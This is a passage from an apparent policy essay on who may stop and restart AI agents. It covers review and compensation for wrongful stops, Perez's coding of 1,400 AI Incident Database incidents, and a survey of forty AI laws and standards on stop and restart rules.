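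Review after a stop can also come too late or achieve too little. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order, partly because it assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this did not breach the judge's ruling, which covered only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Whoever reviews a decision to stop an AI agent should therefore be able to forbid a second stop based on the same evidence.

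### Compensation and published counts

Compensation gives whoever orders a stop a reason to be careful, but too much would make them afraid to act. In the earlier illustration, a deployer paused about 10,000 harmless sessions a month to prevent less than $20,000 in losses. If the law awarded customers $25 for each of those pauses, the deployer would owe $250,000 a month and would probably switch the pauses off. For a pause of an hour or two, an apology and a quick restart are enough. Once a pause has lasted a day, the deployer could refund the subscription for the time lost and pay for losses that the customer can document.

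A company that wants a competitor's agent kept off for longer than a day could be required to deposit security, as under Rule 65. A victim of harassment might not be able to afford the deposit. Maine's version of the rule lets a judge waive security for good cause if the order states the cause (Maine Judicial Branch, 2023). A deployer could also waive the deposit for good cause and state the cause in its decision.

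Because the federal government gives no security, Congress would have to create a separate right to compensation for wrongful government stops. Paying this compensation from a general fund instead of the agency's budget would make officials less likely to hold back in a real emergency, but it would also weaken their incentive to be careful. The agency should therefore at least have to publish what its mistakes cost.

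The published figures should separate pauses from bans, and show who requested each stop, how long it lasted and how often reviewers reversed stops. They should also include complaints that the deployer rejected but later found to be right, because a company could otherwise improve its record by stopping fewer dangerous agents. California and the EU already require reports of serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Perez points out that none of the three provides a public register of these reports.

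### What 1,400 incidents show

Perez began with 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms involving AI. He used 80 to develop his method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the other 1,400 independently of each other. They excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. For the remaining 1,213, they recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system and whether stopping it would have been feasible.

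In 972 incidents, or about 80%, the system was not stopped. In the other 241, the stop usually came from an institution. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government bodies intervened in 58 and courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off 34. Technical cut-offs inside the system stopped only 32.

Financial Express reported an earlier version of the study as finding that roughly 80% of incidents "had no usable stop". The October version supports a weaker claim. In 340 of the 972 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technical means or the legal authority was missing:

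| Type of harm | Legal authority missing | Technical means missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational, such as misinformation | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

For systems that act over several steps with little supervision, the technical means were missing in 30 cases and the legal authority in only 5. This finding is the most relevant to AI agents, but it is based on few cases. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents.

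The coding is also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Perez resolved most disagreements with rules he had fixed in advance, and decided the hardest cases himself. When he rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, he changed five. The 80% legal share depends heavily on a rule that treats deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem. If the 78 disputed cases that Perez settled with this rule were counted as technical, the share would fall to 68%. It could fall further, because both models also cited the rule for about half of the cases they classed as legal.

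The finding that most recorded harms continued without a stop is more secure, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the figure to about 86%. But it doesn't measure how often people fail to stop dangerous AI systems. Suppose 1,000 agents become dangerous and deployers stop 900 of them before they do any harm, so those cases never enter the database. The other 100 cause harm and are recorded, and 80 of them are never stopped. The share of recorded incidents without a stop would then be 80%, although only 8% of the dangerous agents were never stopped.

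The database is even less informative about wrongful stops. It records harm or near harm in which an AI system played a necessary part. If a deployer stops a shopping agent by mistake, the harm is that a customer doesn't get a set of wipers, and the cause is usually a human decision, so the case probably wouldn't be included. A mistaken stop might qualify if an AI monitor made it and a hospital patient suffered as a result. Perez also recorded only how each stop happened, not whether it was justified. His figures would therefore be much the same however many agents deployers had wrongly stopped.

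### What forty AI instruments leave out

Perez surveyed forty AI laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven have a binding requirement about stopping: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two measures each from China and South Korea. Some of these requirements have little to do with dangerous agents. California's law, for instance, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content.

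None of the forty specifies who may authorise a restart, or on what evidence. The EU's Act requires that certain high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define one. A company using such a system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but the Act doesn't specify when use may resume. Chinese rules that took effect in July 2026 require providers of humanlike chatbots to keep records when they limit or stop a service over a major security threat. This is one of the few duties in the survey that require anything to be preserved after a stop.

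The survey deliberately leaves out laws that weren't written for AI, but some of those laws offer protection against shutdown orders. The AI Act applies the EU's general product rules to regulators' orders, which entitles a company to reasons, information about its remedies and usually a chance to be heard. American companies can challenge many official orders in court. These rights belong mainly to the company that receives the order, so they do little for a household whose agent stopped because of it.

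### How strict the restrictions should be

Taken alone, the study supports light restrictions on the first few hours of a stop. Missed stops clearly occur, and in the few cases involving autonomous systems, usually nobody had the technical means to stop them. Requiring permission first would add another obstacle. Software can save a record, give reasons and set an expiry time within seconds of stopping the agent, so requiring these steps wouldn't hinder a stop.

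The study doesn't justify leaving long or broad stops unrestricted, because it has no data on how often they are mistaken. There are few rules on restarting, so an agent stopped by mistake may have no defined way back, which is a reason to limit these stops more strictly. A sensible starting point would be to let a monitor pause one agent for up to four hours, and to require a person's written reasons for anything longer and an independent reviewer's approval after two days. A permanent ban, or the withdrawal of a model that isn't causing immediate harm, should need approval in advance.

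These time limits are guesses, and regulators could use published counts to correct them. If reviewers reversed half of all day-long pauses, deployers should need better evidence to extend a pause beyond the first four hours. If agents often caused harm again after a pause expired, the first period should be longer, or a person should have to approve the restart.
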